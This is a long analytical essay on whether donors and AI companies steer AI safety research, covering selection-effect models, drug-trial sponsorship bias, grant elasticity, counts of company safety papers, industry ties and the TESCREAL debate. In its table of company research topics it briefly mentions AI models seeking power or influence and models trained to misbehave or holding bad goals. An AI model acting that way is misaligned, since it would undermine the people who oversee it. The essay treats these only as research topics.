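Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator's independence depends partly on how it looks to a reasonable outsider, and he asks how people would react if oil companies' shareholders funded the charities behind an environmental inspector. He doesn't claim to have caught anyone softening a report. His concern about trust is a good reason to disclose the ties and look for other funding, since an evaluator that the public doesn't trust is less useful even if its work is excellent. Determining whether the evaluators' findings are biased requires different evidence.

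### Why a small field looks dense

Small fields produce dense maps even when nobody influences anybody. Suppose that everyone in a field has worked at three organisations, chosen at random. If the field has only ten organisations, the chance that two people share at least one is

1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8) ≈ 0.71

With 100 organisations, the same calculation gives about 9% of pairs connected, compared with 71% in the smaller field, even though careers are identical in both fields and neither has any favouritism. For most of its history, AI safety has been closer to the smaller field, with few employers and even fewer funders. An evaluator that wanted staff who understood frontier models would also have had to hire many of them from the companies that built those models.

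One way to allow for this is to shuffle the ties at random many times, keeping each person's number of ties and each organisation's number of people the same. We then check whether the real map has more suspicious connections than the shuffled ones. The small table above has 18 possible arrangements with the same totals. All ten pairs are connected in every one, so finding that everyone is linked is not evidence of unusually close ties. Even the strongest pair, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, share three organisations in 6 of the 18.

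To interpret Bak-Coleman's map, we would need to know whether evaluators' staff have more ties to the companies and their investors than we would expect in a field of this size. It would also help to map, by the same rules, another small field in which outsiders inspect dangerous technology. Nuclear safety is the obvious choice, since the idea of embedded evaluators resembles the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. If the AI map were much denser, that would suggest AI evaluators are unusually close to the industry, but not that this closeness changed their conclusions.

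To test whether ties to a developer change evaluators' conclusions, several evaluators could examine the same model with the same access, some with financial or personal ties to its developer and some without. If those with ties regularly reported fewer serious problems, but not when testing a competitor's models, it would be much harder to explain the difference by the size of the field.

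## How a funder can redirect research without corrupting it

Philosophers of science have modelled how a selection effect can shift a whole field even if every researcher in it stays honest, and in heart medicine such an effect has led to deaths. It is less clear how much this applies to AI safety, because a safety donor doesn't want one particular result in the way a drug company does.

### Selection without corruption

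Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so in the 1970s many cardiologists expected that drugs to suppress them would save lives. They disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, tested whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies funded Morganroth and others who used the quick measure. The companies also funded R. A. Winkle, but cancelled his contracts when he noticed potentially deadly side effects. The researchers who kept their funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and soon even researchers without industry money used the quick measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs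 made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had recommended the same methods before the companies paid him. Several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased the field without needing to corrupt anyone.

They tested this idea in a computer simulation of 20 scientists choosing between a drug and no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without treatment and 45% of the time with the drug. In each round, every scientist runs trials of the option she thinks is better, looks at her colleagues' results and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. The scientists use different methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. The company pays for extra trials by scientists whose methods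 overstate the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field, most often someone who runs many trials.

Even modest funding made the simulated field much less likely to settle on the right answer. The funding made no difference when everyone used the same method, because the company then had nobody to select. Adding a public agency that rewarded the most productive scientists made things worse, because company money had helped make them productive. The agency improved matters only if it ignored company-funded work when judging applicants.

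### A worked example

Suppose two approaches to a problem each have half of a field's researchers, who all produce the same amount of work. A funder doubles the output of everyone who uses approach A. Newcomers then replace the whole generation, and they choose an approach in proportion to its output. If x is A's share of researchers now, its share in the next generation is

x′ = 2x / (2x + (1 − x))

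Starting from 50%, A's share rises to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, although nobody has changed their mind. Other funders can strengthen or weaken the effect:

| Other funding | Output per researcher, A : B | A after one generation | A after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 : 1 | 67% | 80% |
| An agency adds one unit for the most productive | 3 : 1 | 75% | 90% |
| An agency adds one unit for everyone | 3 : 2 | 60% | 69% |
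| A rival donor doubles the output of B | 2 : 2 | 50% | 50% |

The last row describes the main reason to care how concentrated a field's funding is. Two donors with opposite preferences can cancel out each other's influence, but not if one of them provides nearly all the money.

Even if all the original researchers stay, A's share rises from 50% to 58% when the field doubles in size, and to 66% when it doubles again. Selection could therefore matter a good deal in AI safety, where funders are paying to recruit and train many new people.

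The arithmetic is the same whether approach A is right or wrong. If the funder has backed the better approach, selection helps the field reach the truth sooner. A shift towards a donor's favourite approach is therefore not evidence that the field has moved away from the truth.

Holman and Bruner assume that the company knows in advance how each scientist's methods will turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no real funder knows this. In their simulation of 100 scientists, the company starts without this knowledge and learns from the results of the people it funds. It still disrupts the consensus, and does so more easily when methods vary more. A second funder who chooses scientists at random makes it harder for the company to do this.

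Their objection matters less for AI safety, because a donor can read an applicant's research plan and often years of her published opinions. Drug companies also have less freedom than the simulations suggest. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that drug approval rules limit industrial selection by narrowing the range of methods. In AI safety, there is no agreed test for whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so researchers use everything from mathematical theory to experiments on chatbots, giving donors many approaches to choose from.

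### Sharing only the convenient results

Funders can also mislead the public without interfering with the scientists. In 1954 the tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulated this tactic. In the simulation, scientists study a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one, and a propagandist shows policy makers only the genuine results that suggest it is worse. Under many conditions, the scientists conclude that the new treatment is better, while the policy makers become almost certain that it is worse.

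The misleading results arise by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%, a study of ten patients has a 26% chance of finding fewer than five successes, which would make the new treatment look worse. With 1,000 patients, the chance of a misleading result is below 0.1%. The tactic therefore works best when studies are small and the true difference is slight. Adding more scientists can make things worse if policy makers still listen to only a few of them, because the propagandist then has more misleading results to pass on. Journalists who report one study from each side also slow public acceptance of the truth.

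A company that runs its own studies can do something similar by publishing only the ones it likes. Weatherall and colleagues found that this works best when the studies are as small as possible. A company with enough money to test 1,000 patients could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures.

Much of the evidence on whether AI could cause human extinction is indirect, and experts disagree about it, so anyone could select honest papers that make the risk look high or low. A donor who also pays for policy advice or journalism has more opportunity to do this than one who pays only for research.

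### What it costs to move a scientist

Funding people who already agree with you costs less than getting others to change subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured the difference at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the United States. The NIH sometimes asks for proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2–3 million for them. Myers used software to compare these calls with the past papers of about 140,000 scientists, then looked at who applied. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. A chart of his data in the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows that more money raised the odds, but closeness to the scientist's existing work mattered much more.

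Myers compared the two effects to estimate how much money would make up for a less familiar topic. An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of a small change of direction at four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Judging by Myers's online appendix, a change of that size is roughly that of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and next tests a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV instead of a dengue vaccine. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, puts the price of a 30% change in a scientist's work at about $4 million.

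Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

At $4 million each, the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 would buy a 30% change from only about 88 scientists. The price in AI safety is probably lower, since a mathematician has no laboratory equipment to replace. Students cost even less to redirect because they have no established research to give up. If Myers is right, we should expect a donor to have much more influence over who enters the field than over what its senior researchers think.

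The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered hypothetical grants to a national sample of American academics and asked how the money would change their plans. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Researchers at AI safety non-profits generally don't have tenure, so even a long grant may not make them much bolder.

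### What drug trials show

Medicine has the best data on sponsorship because thousands of trials all test whether a treatment works. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

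| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50% of independent studies found a drug effective, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for the studies' conclusions, and there is too little evidence on harms to judge. Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bad methods, and did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer who looks only for sloppy work will therefore miss the bias.

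These comparisons don't rule out that companies might just pay to test better drugs. To address this, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials Wyeth funded, but in only one of three that others funded. Across all the drugs, a product looked 49% more effective when its maker paid for the trial. Most of the gap arose because companies didn't publish disappointing trials, and it shrank after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them.

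AI safety funders could copy that remedy cheaply by asking grantees to register their experiments and publish every result. But this wouldn't remove the bias that comes from choosing which researchers to fund, which arises in Holman and Bruner's model even though the researchers publish everything.

### Control of data and access

Technology companies have a further source of power, because researchers often can't study their products without their help. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its examples from social media. For a study of the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics, but every experiment needed its approval, which the study's official observer called "independence by permission". During the study Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not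 disclose when they published. In an earlier project, academics waited almost two years for Facebook data and later discovered that it left out nearly half of the users with known political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate.

AI researchers have one advantage, since they can download some models and experiment on them without anyone's permission. They still need a company's cooperation to examine its unreleased models, training data or records of how people use its products. A company could favour friendly researchers by granting them this access, without giving them any money.

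This power belongs to whoever runs the company, so most of the donors don't have it, but Elon Musk does. His company X ended affordable data access for academics and sued a research group that had used the site's data to report a rise in hate speech after he bought it. This gives other donors a reason to fund research that doesn't need any company's approval.

### What would a safety donor select for?

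A drug maker wants to hear that its drug works. A donor who owns AI shares and fears extinction has interests that sometimes agree and sometimes conflict:

| Research | Interest as a shareholder | Interest as a safety donor |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more reliable | For | For |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Mixed | For |
| Discrimination and surveillance by current systems | Mostly against | Low priority |
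| How governments could halt AI development | Against | For, if a halt seems workable |

Tests for dangerous abilities can hurt or help a shareholder in an AI company, because a bad result can delay a product, while a good one reassures customers. Strict testing rules might also hurt smaller competitors more than the company itself.

A greedy donor and a sincere one would make similar choices in most of the table. Both would pay for work on reliability, and neither would give much to AI ethics. A field with plenty of reliability research and little AI ethics would be consistent with donors selecting what gets studied, but it wouldn't show why they chose it. The two donors would clearly differ only on research into halting AI. Tallinn supported a pause while he had money in Anthropic, which is some evidence that his shares don't determine his views.

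Some critics compare research on extinction to what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction, in which a company funds sound research on other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola, for instance, has paid for studies of how lack of exercise contributes to obesity. An important weakness in the comparison is that Coca-Cola's studies directed blame away from its product, whereas research on extinction suggests that AI companies' products might kill everyone. Research on extinction could still distract people from smaller harms that are happening now, but it would be an unlikely way to protect an industry from regulation.

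Selection is also more worrying in AI safety than in cardiology because researchers can't run a trial to see which approaches prevent human extinction. Cardiologists eventually ran a trial that showed they were wrong. If donors have favoured a mistaken approach to AI safety, the field may take much longer to find out.

### The case that donors fill gaps

These donations can also be defended on economic grounds. Myers explains that governments fund most basic research because companies can't capture the full value of their discoveries. Companies can't capture the full value of much AI safety research either, since a method that prevents a catastrophe also benefits their competitors. But governments leave gaps too. *The case of philanthropy*, an article about medical research, argues that the NIH rewards safe and predictable proposals, so scientists with risky ideas may have to turn to foundations.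 NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants.

In the simplest version of this account, a donor decides how much a subject needs and pays whatever companies and governments don't:

donor's grants = need − company funding − government funding

If a subject needs $100 million a year and gets $10 million from companies and $20 million from governments, the donor gives the remaining $70 million. The donor then looks dominant, but only because the others have neglected the subject. If governments raised their funding to $80 million, the donor would cut back to $10 million and spend the rest on something else.

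The weak point is that the donor decides what counts as a need. Someone who thinks extinction is likely sees a huge funding gap in AI safety, while an AI ethics researcher may think the field already gets too much money. A donor can also fill a real gap by funding mostly researchers who share its assumptions.

### What each account predicts

Selection, pressure on individual researchers and gap-filling would each leave different traces:

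| Evidence | Selection | Pressure | Gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees' views before their first grant | Already close to the funder's | Often different, then move closer | Varied |
| Who changes the field | Mainly newcomers | Established researchers too | Newcomers, spread across many approaches |
| Governments start funding the subject | Donor keeps paying its favourites | Donor keeps paying to keep its influence | Donor moves on to other subjects |
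| The funder leaves | Its favourites slowly lose ground to rivals | Former grantees soon become more critical | The whole subject shrinks unless others pay |

Selective sharing would show up as a gap between what researchers find on average and what policy makers believe researchers have found. If companies use access to influence results, studies that need a company's permission should report fewer problems than independent studies of the same question.

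Several of these patterns could occur together, so something closer to an experiment would help tell them apart. A funder could record the views of all its applicants, then follow those who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. If the winners' opinions moved towards the funder's and the losers' didn't, that would be evidence of pressure. If the winners kept their opinions but published more and trained more students, it would look like selection. Coefficient Giving would find this difficult because it seeks out most of its grantees and so has few near misses to study. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications and scores them, so it could start with its next round.

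## What studies of papers and researchers have found

Researchers have counted safety papers, co-authors, citations and undisclosed industry ties, mostly to learn how technology companies affect AI research. They have found that company safety teams concentrate on research that also improves products, and that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write their papers separately. We can learn little about donors such as Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna from these counts, because the data don't single out their grants. Histories and interviews examine the donors more directly, but they rest on fewer cases and more interpretation.

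### Which safety topics companies study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorises 80 papers relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse, each under the topic it fits best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their answers, or on substitutes for those judgements | 31 |
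| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce models' tendency to acquire resources or influence | 3 |
| Honesty | Stop models giving answers that contradict what they have learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Replace today's training methods with inherently safer ones | 2 |
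| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Deliberately train models to misbehave, then study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it has bad goals | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. Human feedback does all three, since it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well because few customers notice it. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers, so its founders' interests may matter more than any incentive that all three companies share.

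"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" argues that companies will probably keep neglecting three topics. The first is model organisms, which are AI models deliberately trained to behave dangerously so that researchers can study them. These could alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that had demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory might find it harder to defend itself in court. The second is harm caused by interactions between several companies' systems. It may be unclear whom to blame for such harm, which weakens each company's reason to work on the problem. The third is safety by design, which means building AI systems that are inherently safe. This would take years and might mean giving up the methods that currently work best.

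The counts have serious gaps. Companies don't publish everything, and they have good reason not to disclose how they defend models against attack. The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading. Google DeepMind has a team that studies multi-agent problems, but the count left out some of its papers because the first author was from elsewhere or the title lacked the right words. The data are more than two years old, and Anthropic has since published more research on deliberately misaligned models, as Delaney and colleagues thought it might.

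The control row is the most interesting one for donors. The leading paper on control came from Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, at a time when the companies had published nothing under that name. It looks like the donor was filling a gap, but control research might also appeal to a donor who owned AI shares, because it assumes that companies will keep building and using models they don't fully trust. We would have to look at what else the donor funded to tell these explanations apart.

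People in AI safety have argued openly about whether donors influence interpretability research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the publication had no obvious reason to print the accusation other than its news value. Two interpretability researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, made a similar point more lightly in 2024, writing that "There is free pizza", that students need advisers and that funders need grant recipients.

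Anthropic's large share of the company papers is consistent with Hendrycks's account. But university researchers have their own reasons to study interpretability. As Delaney and colleagues point out, they can do useful work on it without the largest models, and journals and conferences will publish the results. A study of whether grants or university papers on interpretability increased first could help here. If the papers did, donors were probably following the field. If the grants did, and the growth in papers came mostly from people who received them, Hendrycks would have a much stronger case.

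Companies can also steer their own researchers through publication rules. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that communications, policy and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers were less willing to start a project if they expected trouble getting the paper cleared. This is one anonymous account, but if it is typical, studies that count published papers will miss work on unwelcome topics that was never started.

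### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 safety and ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant results. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 45% contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9% both.

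They then linked everyone who had written at least two of the papers to their co-authors. Their main finding is that 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers did 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

It may seem odd that the combined figure is higher than both of the others. The reason is that a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but appears in both groups' figures. For every one of those, there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 collaborations within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, so the combined share is

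(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.83

Collaborations between the fields made up 17% of the total, roughly a third of the share expected if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field (about 49%).

This calculation works only if everyone belongs to one of two groups, but 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out of the 83% or assigned each to a side. That choice matters a lot because these authors are the most likely to connect the fields. But a single ethics term could be enough to put a safety researcher in the mixed group, so that group probably includes many people who do little ethics work.

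Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was 53%, so most of that dependence is a feature of co-author networks in general, where a few people have very many collaborators. Chains of up to five steps are better evidence of separation. They connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The gap between the fields is real but smaller than the headline number suggests.

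The data don't show whether donors caused the split between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding as one possible reason, along with separate conferences and university departments, but they didn't collect funding records. They also excluded preprints and forum posts, where many donor-funded researchers at non-profits publish first. A follow-up study could match authors to grant databases and check whether they worked with fewer ethics researchers after their first grant from a longtermist donor. If they had also worked with few before the grant, the donor probably chose people who were already on one side.

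Part of the gap comes from how people define the fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety should mean any research that tries to prevent harm from AI, including bias, invasion of privacy and misinformation. They say many safety researchers would accept that definition if asked, but in practice use the term for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. They think the label matters because it affects whom governments consult and which proposals funders consider relevant.

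Delaney and colleagues included unlearning papers on removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model, but not those on removing an individual's personal data, even though unlearning research began with privacy. That was reasonable for a study of large-scale risks, but a donor who uses the same boundary can give generously to "AI safety" and never consider a privacy proposal. One argument for the narrow definition is that a donor worried about extinction needs to know how much money goes to that problem, which a broader category would hide.

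Ordinary obstacles also affect which studies researchers do. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about why the field does so few studies with human participants. Most agreed such studies are valuable. The main barriers were time, money and finding participants, and some researchers also described tension with their supervisors or institutions. Researchers with technical backgrounds valued human studies less and worked across disciplines less often.

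Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and many interviewees already had experience with human studies, so the wider field is probably less enthusiastic about such studies. Still, their findings suggest that some research may be neglected because of its cost rather than donors' preferences. Finding out how a chatbot affects a thousand people over six months costs much more than testing it on a fixed set of questions. Donors could pay for participants, so they may bear some responsibility for the shortage of such research even if they never discouraged anyone from doing it.

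### Industry funding and citations

Another way to look for influence is to see whose work researchers cite. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and uses each paper's acknowledgements to identify its funders. Companies funded 4% of papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

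From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with no acknowledged funder. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded research increasingly cites other industry-funded work. The effect seems small, since they put the preference for industry-funded papers over others at about 2%. A small preference can still matter if a growing group has it for years, but industry-funded research is far from citing only itself.

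Both results could have innocent explanations. Companies may fund researchers who were already successful, or fund work in areas that need expensive computers, where the most relevant earlier papers also came from companies. The method also misses a lot, because company employees may not acknowledge their employer as a funder and the database did not include NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The data end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

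The study's biggest limitation for this subject is that it groups philanthropists and governments together. A paper funded by Coefficient Giving would count as non-industry-funded, just like one funded by the National Institutes of Health. Researchers could use the same method to separate the two groups, then test whether papers funded by AI safety donors also favour one another.

AI ethics research also has ties to industry. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study that found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Anyone who discounts AI safety research because of such ties would have to discount much of AI ethics research too.

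### Undisclosed ties in social media research

In the most thorough study of hidden ties to industry, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to find which of the 1,210 authors had received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked at those companies or written papers with their employees. They counted ties that fell within the period covered by the journal's own rules on competing interests, which ranges from three to five years.

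| | Share with an industry tie |
|---|---|
| All 295 articles, counting only ties that the article mentions | 20% |
| All 295 articles, counting ties in the public record | 49% |
| The 227 articles that declare no competing interests | 42% |
| Individual authors | 21% |
| Academic editors | 34% |
| Reviewers whose names the journals published | 30% |

About half the articles have an industry tie, although only a fifth of authors do, because one author with a tie is enough for an article to count and the same well-connected people appear often. The top tenth of authors account for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate the ties of anonymous reviewers, and conclude that at most one article in five had no industry connection among its authors, editors or reviewers.

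They sorted the articles into five topics based on the earlier work each article cited. In three topics, industry ties were about as common as in the whole sample. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which includes many experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how platforms and networks behave. Companies presumably prefer research on their users' mistakes to research on faults in their products.

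Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim that companies caused the difference. Companies might have chosen researchers who already studied users. Researchers of network behaviour may also have needed less help from companies, if they could work with public data or mathematical models. The most common tie was co-writing a paper with a company employee, which is much weaker than depending on the company for a salary. The study shows that disclosure has failed, but it only suggests that the ties changed anyone's choice of topic.

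Searches of public records can miss most industry funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public data contained only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Comparisons between topics can still be informative when ties are missed. If 60% of papers on one topic and 30% on another have ties, and a search finds ties in half of those papers on each topic, the observed figures are 30% and 15%. The gap is smaller, but the first topic still has the higher figure. The comparison could mislead if ties are easier to find in one topic than in the other.

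### How the safety community forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined four parts of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes the project as a study of the community's "epistemic culture", meaning the shared habits by which a group decides what it knows.

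Reading groups, forums, career advice, forecasts and jobs can reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, find a forum that discusses AI risk, and take career advice from people she meets there. She reads forecasts that convince her the problem is urgent. She then gets a job at an AI company, and the next group of students reads her papers. Donors pay for much of this and can strengthen the cycle without telling anyone what to conclude.

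Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, offered the largest prize. In 2022 it announced awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, wrote that one purpose was to expose those assumptions to outside scrutiny. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and Beckstead said the prizes would very probably never be paid.

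This sort of influence is hard to judge because the prize could have changed the donor's mind and also narrowed the field's attention. Offering critics $1.5 million invites challenges to the donor's belief, but it also gives clever people a strong reason to spend three months on the donor's question instead of their own, and to frame their answers in ways the judges would find persuasive.

Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth and did not compare it with others. Economists and physicists also have favourite journals, famous teachers and prizes, and many believe what their colleagues believe. We would need a comparison to know whether AI safety is unusually uniform or just unusually young. The field is probably more geographically concentrated than most. Transformer describes researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London who live with, date and work alongside people from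 the organisations that fund them or that they study.

Campos and Schiff trace how the donors and their ideas changed. MIRI began in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, and turned to the dangers five years later. It grew out of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Its researchers came to think that making AGI safe was extremely difficult and that progress might suddenly accelerate. For years, they and a few Oxford philosophers defined the subject of AGI safety, with money from a small group of donors.

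That changed around 2015 and 2016, when people closer to effective altruism became more powerful. Campos and Schiff name Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as the main figures. These three thought that AI would improve more gradually and that researchers could learn to make it safe by experimenting on real systems, ideally inside the companies that built them. Open Philanthropy then became the largest funder, paying for courses, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. Campos and Schiff write that its money let it "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

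The centre of the field therefore moved towards the main funder's view while the field's funding grew, as we would expect from a selection effect. But the field also had another good reason to move. In the 2010s, machine learning began to produce systems worth experimenting on, and theorists who had planned for a different kind of AI had to adapt. Open Philanthropy also helped to keep MIRI going, which a funder trying to eliminate a rival view would probably not have done. The chapter doesn't separate these causes. Like some other accounts, it also treats OpenAI's $1 billion pledge as paid.

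A funder's mistakes last longer if nobody checks the results. Campos and Schiff note that the field grew up before it had university courses or established experts, so donors supported people without the usual credentials and forums without formal peer review. Speed was another reason to avoid journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

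Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, made a first attempt to measure how often alignment papers are independently checked. None of the ten papers in his pilot cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main result, although nine discussed their own limitations. With only ten papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison group from the rest of AI research. He is expanding the sample to at least 30 papers with a second coder.

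### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres have proposed a much broader explanation. They argue that one family of ideologies motivates both the people who build AGI and many of those who fear it. Their name for it, TESCREAL, is an acronym:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance themselves, perhaps to the point of living indefinitely.
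- **Extropianism:** we should settle space and create or become new kinds of minds.
- **Singularitarianism:** people will create an intelligence greater than their own fairly soon.
- **Cosmism:** very similar to extropianism.
- **Rationalism:** the online movement that developed around Yudkowsky and MIRI.
- **Effective altruism and longtermism:** the movement and the moral view that inspired much of the funding for AI safety.

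According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the ideas that motivate much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres believe that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that movement survive among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead because, they argue, a machine meant to do everything can't be properly tested.

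Their argument explains why people who fear AGI have so often helped to build it. Someone who thinks AGI could bring either paradise or extinction has a strong reason to make sure the right people build it first. Torres compares effective altruists with effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and says the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical". MIRI's history also fits, since the people who wanted to hasten AGI later became its best-known opponents.

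The writer Ozy Brennan accepts part of this. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* compares the people grouped under the term to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in voting and free speech. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it costs lives, but both assume that AI will transform the world and that human minds are not unique. The concept of TESCREAL can help outsiders notice these shared assumptions.

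Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space. The worry also does not require special concern for people in the distant future, because most people who share it expect dangerous AI within decades. Torres and the longtermists therefore disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill people alive today. The earlier comparison with bednets supports Brennan on this point.

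Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't require everyone who works on AI to hold every TESCREAL belief. Globaia, in its digest of their paper, notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, and that the claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. This makes the argument fairer to individuals but harder to test. If supporters and opponents of the AI companies both count as TESCREAL, and people can be affected without knowing it, it is not obvious what evidence would count against the theory.

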